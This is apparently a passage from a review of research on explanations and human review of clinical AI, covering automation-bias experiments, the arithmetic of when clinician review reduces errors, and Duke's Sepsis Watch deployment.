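In a second study by Furby and colleagues, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. They played significantly better when they also saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, than when they saw only the advice. Letting them edit the concepts did not significantly improve their play further. Bogani and colleagues object that a card game is not a typical use of these models and that sliders are a confusing way to edit concepts that are either true or false.

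### Do clinicians' ratings predict their decisions?

Most research with clinicians asks what they think of an explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. In 37 of them the explanations were attributions, which usually take the form of heat maps. Only six used concepts. The typical study involved about ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated just eight studies as having a low risk of bias. (The largest of those eight, with 118 participants, tested people without medical expertise.)

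Most studies do not evaluate explanations. In ultrasound research, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (2026) counts only 17 of 387 studies that did more than display them.

Clinicians' ratings were largely favourable. Among the studies in Ud Din's review that measured each outcome directly, the results were positive in

- 25 of 33 for whether clinicians understood the explanation
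- 24 of 33 for trust or confidence
- 20 of 22 for whether the explanation seemed useful in practice
- 23 of 34 for the quality of decisions.

Some of the studies behind the last figure compare clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither, so the figure is weaker support for explanations than it seems. In one of these studies, which the review counts as positive, Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to read brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the added gain from the heat map was not significant. When the heat map prompted surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong.

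The same pattern appears in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days with the model's predictions. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not significant.

Clinicians may also misjudge how well they understand what they see. In another of the low-risk studies, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of explanation and often overestimated how well they understood them. A questionnaire alone would not have revealed this overestimation.

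Low ratings can also be misleading. In Bogani's study, participants who edited concepts rated the model lower than the answer-only group did on whether it could outperform a human novice. In the sparrow task, the participants who edited concepts also classified most accurately. They may have trusted the model less because they had looked at its mistakes, as a checker should. A hospital that chose its software by satisfaction scores would count these lower ratings against the editable version.

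### Explanations of wrong answers

Explanations matter most for safety when the model is wrong. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept a wrong answer. Their results were far less favourable than the ratings, with two positive, two negative, one mixed, and one showing no effect.

Both positive studies came from Cabitza and colleagues, who designed their displays to make clinicians deliberate. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis side by side. Their accuracy improved, and their trust better matched the system's reliability.

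*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), one of the negative studies, compared several kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a patient needs to be in hospital. The ten clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time, in a test that deliberately included cases it had misclassified. Bergomi and colleagues describe a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes people trust the advice more. In the other negative study, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The extra detail made their diagnoses less accurate and had no effect on their trust. The study that found no effect gave 16 orthopaedists coloured heat maps.

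The mixed result is the most relevant to the proposed workflow, because it comes from the only one of the six studies that displayed something like clinical features. Gallée and colleagues showed scores for named attributes, along with typical examples, to six clinicians. The clinicians became more confident in the model's predictions whether or not the predictions were correct. Named features can evidently reassure people just as heat maps can, at least if people read them without checking them against the image.

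Six small studies can't establish how often explanations do harm, but they are enough to show that the favourable ratings aren't evidence of safety. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the kind of explanation matters at least as much as whether there is one, and they consider examples and concepts more promising than heat maps. They have little evidence for concepts. Their table of methods lists only two studies that used concept bottleneck models. Three others used TCAV, which estimates how strongly a concept influences a model that need not compute its answer from that concept.

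### Useful to whom, and for what?

The larger of the two concept bottleneck studies, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025), comes from Denmark. It presents a model that assesses whether an ultrasound image is good enough for measuring a fetus. The model first outlines the anatomy, then scores properties that sonographers already look for, such as symmetry and magnification, and uses these scores to decide whether the image meets the standard. The scores are meant to show the person scanning what to improve.

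The researchers showed 12 example images to 46 clinicians from six hospitals and asked whether the model's feedback was useful. The clinicians rated the outlines as useful in 72.4% of cases and the property scores in 75.0%. Trainees found the scores useful less often (67%) than experts (80%). Participants also tended to find the feedback less useful for poor images, which are the ones that need correcting.

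Two experts separately checked whether the feedback was correct. They agreed with the model's outlines in 83.3% of cases and with its property scores in 74.2%. If roughly a quarter of the scores are questionable, a clinician who finds them useful may sometimes be following bad advice, and a favourable rating does not show whether the advice was correct.

Ud Din and colleagues class this study as a prospective clinical deployment, but the model analysed recordings of real scans, and the clinicians rated examples of its feedback. Bashir and colleagues say they did not measure whether the model improved anyone's scans or any patient's outcome. The clinicians also could not change a score they disagreed with, which Bashir and colleagues see as a limit on genuine collaboration. The study is good evidence that clinicians from several hospitals can understand such features and often welcome them.

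In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025), experienced gastroenterologists indicated that concept-based explanations were not yet ready to give doctors useful information in the clinic, though they could help model developers.

Researchers have tried both heat maps and concepts with radiologists for prostate MRI. Ud Din and colleagues describe two studies by Gulum and colleagues, each with ten participants, that tested heat maps and similar attributions. In one, the explanations did not help radiologists find more lesions. In the other, radiologists rated them poorly for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the highlighted areas were in the wrong place.

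Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*, related their model's output to features from PI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the seven clinicians who tested the system understood and trusted it, and scored lesions more accurately.

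The contrast favours concepts, but the studies also differed in other ways. They used different models, and an explanation is likely to look better when the model behind it is more accurate. Ud Din's table lists a heat-map method among those Hamm and colleagues used, so their radiologists may not have been judging concepts alone. Under the review's rules, any study with fewer than ten clinicians counts as having a high risk of bias. A fair comparison would give the same radiologists the same model's answers, with heat maps for some scans, concepts for others and no explanation for the rest.

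Hamm's team also suggests that displaying PI-RADS features may help radiologists identify obvious misclassifications by the model, according to Diagnostic Imaging. This is plausible, since a radiologist can look at a lesion and see that a feature the model named is missing. The benefit depends on whether radiologists would check the lesion when the model is wrong, and then overrule the model.

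## Do clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

Researchers test this by planting errors. They give clinicians cases with known answers, make the model's output wrong for some of them, and see how the clinicians do on those cases compared with similar cases that they judge alone. The harm from automation bias is then

unaided accuracy − accuracy when the model is wrong

A clinician who ignored the model, or caught every mistake, would score zero on this measure. Some studies instead compare how clinicians perform with wrong outputs and with correct ones. This gives a bigger number because it also counts the benefit of correct outputs.

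*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A doctor who agrees with a wrong model hasn't necessarily relied on it, because they might have misread the scan anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that simple measures miss this distinction. Researchers can capture it by recording the doctor's decision both before and after the advice, as in the scheme from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). But this changes the workflow, and doctors who have already committed to a decision may treat the advice differently.

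### How far wrong advice misleads

The problem is older than deep learning. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

Dratsch and colleagues later ran a reader study that the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

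| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced groups did much better, but even the most experienced one misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, either by following the system or by making another mistake. The table doesn't show results without the system, so part of each drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

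Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did measure unaided accuracy. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. Each clinician judged two cases without a model, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

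Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. Adding heat maps to the biased models did not improve accuracy significantly, and even the upper end of the confidence interval, a gain of 7.2 points, is less than the 11.3 points lost.

Some of the maps highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as an older patient's low bone density. To use that clue, a clinician has to realise that the model is inferring the patient's age from the X-ray. A display that named age as the reason would probably have been easier to challenge, but the experiment didn't include one.

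### A model that gets worse

In these experiments, wrong outputs were mixed with correct ones. A model can also break down as a whole, as the eye-scan system did on an unfamiliar scanner. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, simulated such a breakdown. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers reduced its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

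*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which gave the physicians another reason for suspicion. Only six of the 48 physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

Automation bias doesn't explain the whole fall. A physician who relies on a good AI for difficult sounds loses that help when it fails, however alert they are. A score of 58% is also respectable when the AI is always wrong, because physicians had to reject its advice to answer correctly. The low rate of noticing is more worrying, because physicians who correct single outputs without realising that the system has failed won't report the failure, and their colleagues will keep using the system.

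The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and most real failures are less abrupt than those tested. The study describes its evidence as initial.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors a different way to discover that an AI was wrong, by seeing whether their patients recovered. In the first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give a new drug to 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classed half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome straight after making their decision.

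Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero.

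The doctors did struggle to learn from the evidence in front of them, as Vinas and colleagues conclude, but that evidence was hard to interpret. A doctor who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves about three untreated, too few to learn how patients do without the drug. In the first experiment, a typical doctor could compare about 27 treated patients who had one label with 17 who had the other. With so few patients, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by ten percentage points or more about half the time.

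The experiments also had no group that worked without labels, and people tend to overrate useless treatments even without AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease. Still, the doctors' ratings moved towards labels that their own results did not support. One doctor's experience would seldom have been enough to prove the labels wrong, but a hospital that pooled the results of all 105 doctors would easily have seen the error. The heart-sound study also supports monitoring by the organisation across thousands of decisions.

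### Doctors who improved on bad advice

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, obtained a more encouraging result. Their model recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It compares the patient with similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under 12 treatment plans and recommends the plan with the lowest risk. In the records of 6,928 patients, its choices looked better overall than those of the treating doctors, but it did significantly worse in some kinds of complex case, where doctors most want help.

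The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 US critical care physicians. The model's real advice on these cases was often poor, so the researchers didn't need to plant errors. Five sepsis experts had already rated the possible treatments. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, while always following the model's recommendation would have achieved 31.8%. Physicians who saw the recommendation and decided for themselves reached 56.3%. The gain over unaided physicians was not significant, but the poor advice clearly did not lower physicians' performance to 31.8%.

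Physicians seem to have done this by adjusting the advice. The treatment plans form a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who moved one square away from it chose an optimal treatment much more often than those who moved further. But physicians picked the exact recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions when they could see it, compared with 8.0% when they couldn't. This increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

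Some of the difference between the two studies may arise because a doctor can use part of a treatment plan that is nearly right, but no part of a wrong label on a heart sound.

Sivaraman and colleagues expected less prescriptive advice to make physicians think for themselves. They showed some physicians two or three options to consider, and others a list of treatments to avoid. Physicians shown options chose optimal treatments 47.9% of the time. Those shown treatments to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than physicians given a single recommendation (56.3%). A few physicians said disagreeing with the AI made them think harder about the patient. One "felt like someone else was watching over me". Several physicians shown options found it confusing when the options conflicted.

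### When does review reduce errors?

Reviewers can also reject outputs that were right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes research in which physicians frequently dismissed correct suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Whether review helps therefore depends on three rates:

- e, the share of the model's outputs that are wrong
- c, the share of those wrong outputs that the clinician catches and corrects
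- f, the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides

After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose that a model is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients, and that a clinician catches 40% of its errors but overrides 5% of its correct outputs. The clinician fixes 40 errors, leaves 60, and introduces 45 new ones by overriding correct outputs. The total is now 105 errors, so the review has raised the error rate from 10% to 10.5%.

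Review reduces errors only if the clinician fixes more outputs than they spoil, so ec has to exceed (1 − e)f. Dividing by e gives the break-even catch rate:

c = (1 − e)f ÷ e

In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.1, or 45%. The rate rises steeply as the model improves:

| Model's error rate | Break-even if clinicians override 5% of correct outputs | Break-even if they override 1% |
|---|---|---|
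| 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 10% | 45% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 2% | 245% | 49% |

If a model is wrong in 2% of cases and a clinician overrides 5% of its correct outputs, the overall error rate rises to 4.9%, even if the clinician catches every one of the model's errors.

Measured catch rates are often low. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, review at that catch rate would help only if clinicians overrode fewer than 1.8% of correct outputs. Among the radiologists in Dratsch's study, only the very experienced would have reached the 45% catch rate in the example, and they would have barely reached it.

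The heart-sound study allows a rough estimate of f. When the AI was 90% reliable, the physicians were right about 81% of the time, so they would have been right more often if they had accepted all its answers. That gap means they rejected at least 10% of its correct answers. When the AI was always wrong, the same physicians were right about 58% of the time. Their review therefore lowered accuracy by about 9 points in the first case and raised it by about 58 in the second. On those figures, review would improve overall accuracy only if the AI spent more than about 13% of the time in total failure.

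The calculation rests on assumptions that can push the answer either way:

- Every caught error becomes a correct decision. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. If only three in four rejections lead to the right answer, the 45% becomes 60%.
- All errors do equal harm. If an error that the clinician leaves in place does five times as much harm as one that the clinician introduces, the break-even rate falls from 45% to 9% for the model with 10% errors, and from 245% to 49% for the one with 2%.
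- The three rates don't affect one another. In practice, a clinician who overrides more freely will probably catch more errors and spoil more correct outputs, and one who hardly ever sees an error may stop looking.
- The alternative is the model working alone. Where that is unlawful or unacceptable, the useful comparison is with a clinician working alone.

The second assumption matters most in medicine. A reviewer who catches only a few errors can be worth having if those are the lethal ones, such as a rapid infusion for a patient with failing kidneys. Reviewers can also consider information the model never received, including what the patient wants, and can explain the decision to the patient. But a hospital that keeps a review step for these benefits shouldn't also claim that the step makes the model more accurate unless it has measured c and f.

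### Should the clinician decide first?

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying on clinicians' vigilance and suggest designing the work to support it. One popular design, cognitive forcing, makes people stop and think before they can accept a machine's answer, for instance by having them commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance.

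In the heart-sound study, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw the answer first, and in the last block they did worse, at 52% against 65%. With only 48 physicians, that last difference could be chance. But an independent first opinion should have been most valuable with an AI that was always wrong.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared seeing the AI's analysis first with answering first, for 70 US physicians diagnosing written cases with a version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those using only conventional resources scored 75%. The 3-point difference was not significant, although seeing the AI first gave significantly better final diagnoses and next steps. The researchers planted no errors,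 and the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how either order performs when the AI is wrong.

The trial also exposed a flaw in asking the AI second. The physicians pasted their own answers into the system, which was supposed to analyse the case independently but tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. Software could avoid the problem by completing its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

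### Showing doubt

There is better evidence for displaying uncertainty. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and three of the six recommendations contained a serious planted error. A randomly chosen group also saw a two-part nudge, made up of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for the case at hand.

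The light was based on confidence ratings from three language models from different families. According to the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red when their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green when it was 100%, and orange in between. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Few other remedies have been tested, as this one was, in a randomised trial with physicians and planted errors. But the 7.6-point gain covers all six cases, and some of it could have come from green lights that encouraged physicians to accept correct advice, because the trial tested both parts of the nudge together. Physicians also earned points for supporting evidence and sensible next steps, so the score does not measure how often they caught the errors.

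Planted errors may also make the traffic light look more effective than it is. A researcher put these errors into the advice, so the three models had no particular tendency to make them and could disagree. If the models shared a mistake, as the five eye-scan networks could, the physician would see a green light for a wrong answer.

### Reviewing fewer cases

Clinicians can also use a measure of the model's uncertainty to choose which cases to review. Suppose a model is wrong for 20 of 1,000 patients and flags 100 cases as uncertain, including 12 of the errors. Suppose also that reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see and wrongly override 5% of the correct outputs. If they review every case, they fix 12 errors and introduce 49, which leaves 57 errors. If they review only the flagged cases, they fix about 7 and introduce about 4, which leaves about 17. That is slightly fewer than the 20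 errors the model makes without review, and it takes a tenth of the work of reviewing every case.

This still leaves eight errors among the 900 cases that nobody reviews. Random audits could show how common such errors are, but often too late to help the patients affected. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which developers test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts check random samples of its work once it is on the market. The article argues for this approach but does not report a trial of it. The arithmetic also depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong, which a hospital would have to confirm on its own patients.

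### Training and lost skill

Teaching clinicians about AI does not protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-4o advice on six cases, but for one group the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

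The group with planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. Only half of its cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Every participant had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether training affected automation bias, though Ashoo interprets it as showing that training made no difference. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

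Other kinds of training may work better. The *Doctors vs. Algorithms* lead author told Digital Health Insights that training in critical thinking reduces the illusion that a useless treatment works (*Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence*, 2026). This illusion is related to, but different from, failing to catch a wrong output.

In the laboratory, a simple warning can make people less likely to repeat an AI's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted 60 images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on 50 images and wrong advice on the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. Participants kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after they stopped receiving its advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used a similar task, also took the AI away, and found that warning people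 about AI error reduced this effect.

In these experiments, participants picked up a bad habit during one session of a task they had only just learned. This is related to deskilling, the loss of ability through reliance on a machine, but narrower. To find out whether radiologists get worse at reading images over years of AI assistance, researchers would have to test them without the AI before and after a long period of use.

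### Features that clinicians can check quickly

People defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is the best general reason to expect the workflow proposal to help. A labelled patch of fluid that an ophthalmologist can compare with the scan in a few seconds should get more scrutiny than a risk score that would take ten minutes to reconstruct. But the evidence is indirect and doesn't establish that a quick check helps clinicians catch more errors. In the heart-sound study, many physicians failed to act on a noticeable mismatch.

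Checking features also won't reveal when a model draws a wrong conclusion from a true feature, as happened with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. If Jabbour's biased model had displayed "aged 84", a clinician could have confirmed the age in the record, and that might even have made the wrong prediction more convincing.

An experiment on this workflow should therefore plant two kinds of errors, false features and wrong conclusions drawn from true ones. Hospitals could do the same in routine work. Neely proposes that organisations seed known errors into the cases that people review, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. In a clinic, the software would have to withdraw each seeded error before it could affect a patient.

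A few dozen such errors would be too few for the hospital to tell whether its reviewers were removing errors or adding them. If reviewers caught 12 of 30, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, a range that includes the break-even rate of 45%.

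## What happens when these workflows are used in real care?

Doctors and nurses have to check a model's output alongside their other work, and the hospital has to decide who checks what and what happens next. One of the fullest accounts of such an arrangement is Sendak and colleagues' 2020 description of Sepsis Watch, a deep learning tool they built at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina.

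Sepsis Watch tests only part of the proposed workflow. Staff see some clinical information beside the risk score, but the model calculates the score from far more data, and the workflow has no step for correcting an item and getting a new score. Sepsis Watch does test how far good organisation can make up for a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

### From a score to a phone call

Duke's earlier software for detecting sepsis showed pop-ups in the patient record, more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, and patient outcomes did not improve.

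In 2016 a group of front-line physicians proposed another attempt. They believed most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up after detection. A US government quality measure called SEP-1 requires dozens of steps in the six hours after sepsis is detected, and a busy department can easily miss one. So the team designed most of the software to track treatment. They started in the emergency department, where more than 40% of the hospital's sepsis cases arose.

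The workflow has four steps:

1. Every hour, the model scores each adult patient from their medical history, vital signs and laboratory results. Every five minutes, the software also checks whether the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis.
2. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team looks through patient cards on a tablet. A red card means a score above 60%, and a black card means that the patient meets the criteria.
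3. The nurse telephones the emergency physician about every red or black card. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis independently.
4. The physician decides. If the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse moves the card to a treatment page and follows the patient until every recommended step is complete. If not, the card goes to a page of screened patients.

The black cards come from explicit criteria, so a nurse can check them against the chart. The red cards are the only ones staff are asked to act on without being able to trace the basis for them. The black cards also limit the harm from a missed prediction, because a patient with a low score still appears on the tablet after meeting the criteria.

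Most red cards are false alarms. At the 60% threshold, the model's precision was 20%, so about four in five flagged patients did not have what the model predicted. The team's documentation describes the score as the probability that a patient will meet the sepsis criteria within four hours, but if that were true, at least 60% of the red cards would be right. A nurse who told a physician that the patient had a 60% chance of sepsis would overstate the risk about threefold. In practice, the nurse gives the physician the risk category, which avoids some of this problem.

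### Why the team did without explanations

The comparison with laboratory tests was only one of the team's reasons for not explaining the scores. Regulations promote standard treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, so knowing why a score was high would rarely change what the physician did. The team also doubted that clinicians wanted to shift more of their attention from patients to technology.

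The developers focused on local testing. They trained the model on Duke's own records, then tested it on six months of more recent emergency visits, where its AUC was 0.94. For three months before launch, the model ran silently, and only four clinicians who had helped design it could access it.

The team summarised what they knew on one page modelled on a drug label. They wrote there that the model is not interpretable and gives no rationale for a high score. They warned against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and said that staff should stop using it if its performance deteriorated or clinicians raised concerns about its use.

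Adam Hart's patient in Nevada shows a limit of the argument from standard treatment. Her failing kidneys were a reason to depart from the protocol even if the sepsis alert was right. But an explanation of the alert probably wouldn't have mentioned her dialysis catheter either. The Duke team guarded against this kind of mistake by deliberately preserving the physician's freedom to decide. It also helps that a false alarm at Duke leads to a phone call, not directly to an infusion.

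### What the observers saw

An anthropologist with independent funding studied the project as it developed. The research included 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators, and more than 30 hours of observing clinical work.

Before phoning a physician, the nurses left the app and read through the patient's full record, a step that nobody had designed. They expected questions and wanted to be able to describe the whole patient. One interviewee called this "due diligence". Over time they became skilled at assessing sepsis remotely, although nurses traditionally assess patients in person. They also had to manage their relationship with the physicians they were interrupting, some of whom did not know in the first few weeks what the calls were about.

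The physicians interviewed in Ghent wanted to question an AI as they would a colleague. At Duke, they could have discussed the patient with a colleague by phone, but not the inner workings of the score. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations but a model's outputs don't, and that getting from an output to a decision takes a lot of work, much of which the nurses did.

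The observers also thought that staff might have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later. That is encouraging, since participants in many laboratory studies get only one session and no chance to adjust. But interviews can't show how many wrong scores staff followed, or whether they ended up trusting the model the right amount.

### The cost of a check

The time that a hospital spends on checking depends on the model's precision:

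time per correct alert = time per check ÷ precision

Sendak and colleagues do not report how long a check took. If reading the chart and making the call took six minutes, then at a precision of 20% the nurse would spend 6 ÷ 0.20 = 30 minutes for each red card that proved right. At 10%, the nurse would spend an hour. For each correct card, the physician would also take five calls at 20% precision and ten at 10%, often while treating someone else.

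The hospital could raise the threshold to reduce calls, but it would then miss some patients or find them later. Front-line clinicians at Duke reviewed charts in several rounds before choosing a threshold. They had to decide how much of their colleagues' time an earlier diagnosis was worth, which the model's accuracy figures don't measure.

Doctors could dismiss Duke's old pop-ups with a single click, but a doctor who cancels an alert in a second has hardly checked anything. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) makes the general point that a nominal human in the loop is not enough when clinicians lack the time to question outputs or receive too many of them. Sepsis Watch instead sent the alerts to a nurse responsible for watching the tablet. The hospital also created a full-time job working with the clinicians and departments involved.

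The nurse had to phone the physician about every flagged patient and had no authority to discard an alert, so false alerts reached the physician too. Letting nurses filter the alerts would save physicians' time, but a nurse could then dismiss a correct alert without the physician knowing.

### "We built it, we own it"

Sendak and colleagues apply the word "accountability" mainly to the people who design and run the tool. Innovation teams at Duke usually handed a pilot over after 12 months, but this team continued to maintain the model under the agreement "we built it, we own it". A committee of clinical and technical leaders met every month to review progress, discuss individual patients whose treatment had gone wrong and decide on changes. An external board oversaw safety. The team also set improvement targets in advance and talked openly about switching the system off if it missed those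 targets.

They kept a 55-inch screen in their office showing the live app and a summary of the model's scores. The system was available 99.34% of the time during the six-month pilot, which implies about 29 hours of downtime. Once, the data stopped updating. That fault can be more dangerous than a blank screen, because the nurse at the tablet may be unable to tell an old score from a new one.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. Sepsis Watch was strongest on institutional governance, and it left professional accountability with the physician who made the diagnosis.

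The Duke workflow offered patients much less. Agyei proposes that hospitals plan how they will tell patients about problems with AI and provide redress. At Duke, an ethics board reviewed the project, and the team relied on emergency staff to maintain patients' trust during ordinary care. Sendak and colleagues describe no way for a patient to question a score. As they describe it, the workflow was also only partly traceable. The position of a card shows whether the physician chose to treat, but they mention no record of the reason. If a physician dismissed a red card and the patient later died, an investigator would need to find the explanation in the ordinary notes or rely on someone's memory.

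The arrangement is also hard to reproduce at other hospitals. Duke licensed the model to a company, Cohere Med, in July 2019. Another hospital could acquire the same model and fact sheet, but it would need its own nurses, its own committee, and people willing to take responsibility for the result.

### Did patients do better?

The fact sheet reports that the workflow improved compliance with the recommended treatment steps. This is relevant because the physicians had identified follow-up as the main problem. But compliance measures what staff did, and the 2020 paper gives no figures for deaths or other patient outcomes. The team had registered a clinical trial to evaluate the tool's impact.

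Comparing death rates from sepsis before and after the launch can be misleading, because a detection tool can change which patients are diagnosed. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 1,000 patients in a year and 100 of them die, close to the one in ten that Duke reported. The next year, a new tool prompts staff to diagnose another 250 people with mild sepsis, whose illness they would previously have recorded as something else. Five of these patients die, as they would have without the tool. The death rate among patients with sepsis is now 105 in 1,250, or 8.4%, about a sixth lower than before, even though the tool has saved nobody.

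Counting deaths among everyone who comes to the emergency department would avoid this error, but it would not separate the neural network's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. Duke's physicians also got monthly case reviews and presentations about sepsis, and a nurse followed up on unfinished treatment. Any of these might have helped on its own.

A trial could separate the effect of the black-box predictions from that of the rest of the workflow. Some hospitals, chosen at random, would get the nurse, the phone calls, the tracking and the black cards, and the others would get all of that plus the red cards. The difference in deaths among all emergency patients between the two groups would then be the effect of the predictions. Randomising individual patients would work less well, because a physician who had learned from calls about some patients would treat the others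 differently too.

Observation showed that nurses were reading the full record before each call, which a trial that counted only deaths would have missed. A hospital that copied the official workflow without that habit might get worse results. Observers can also find out which alerts physicians ignore and how long checks take, but they can't tell what would have happened to the same patients without the tool.

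Few AI medical devices have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

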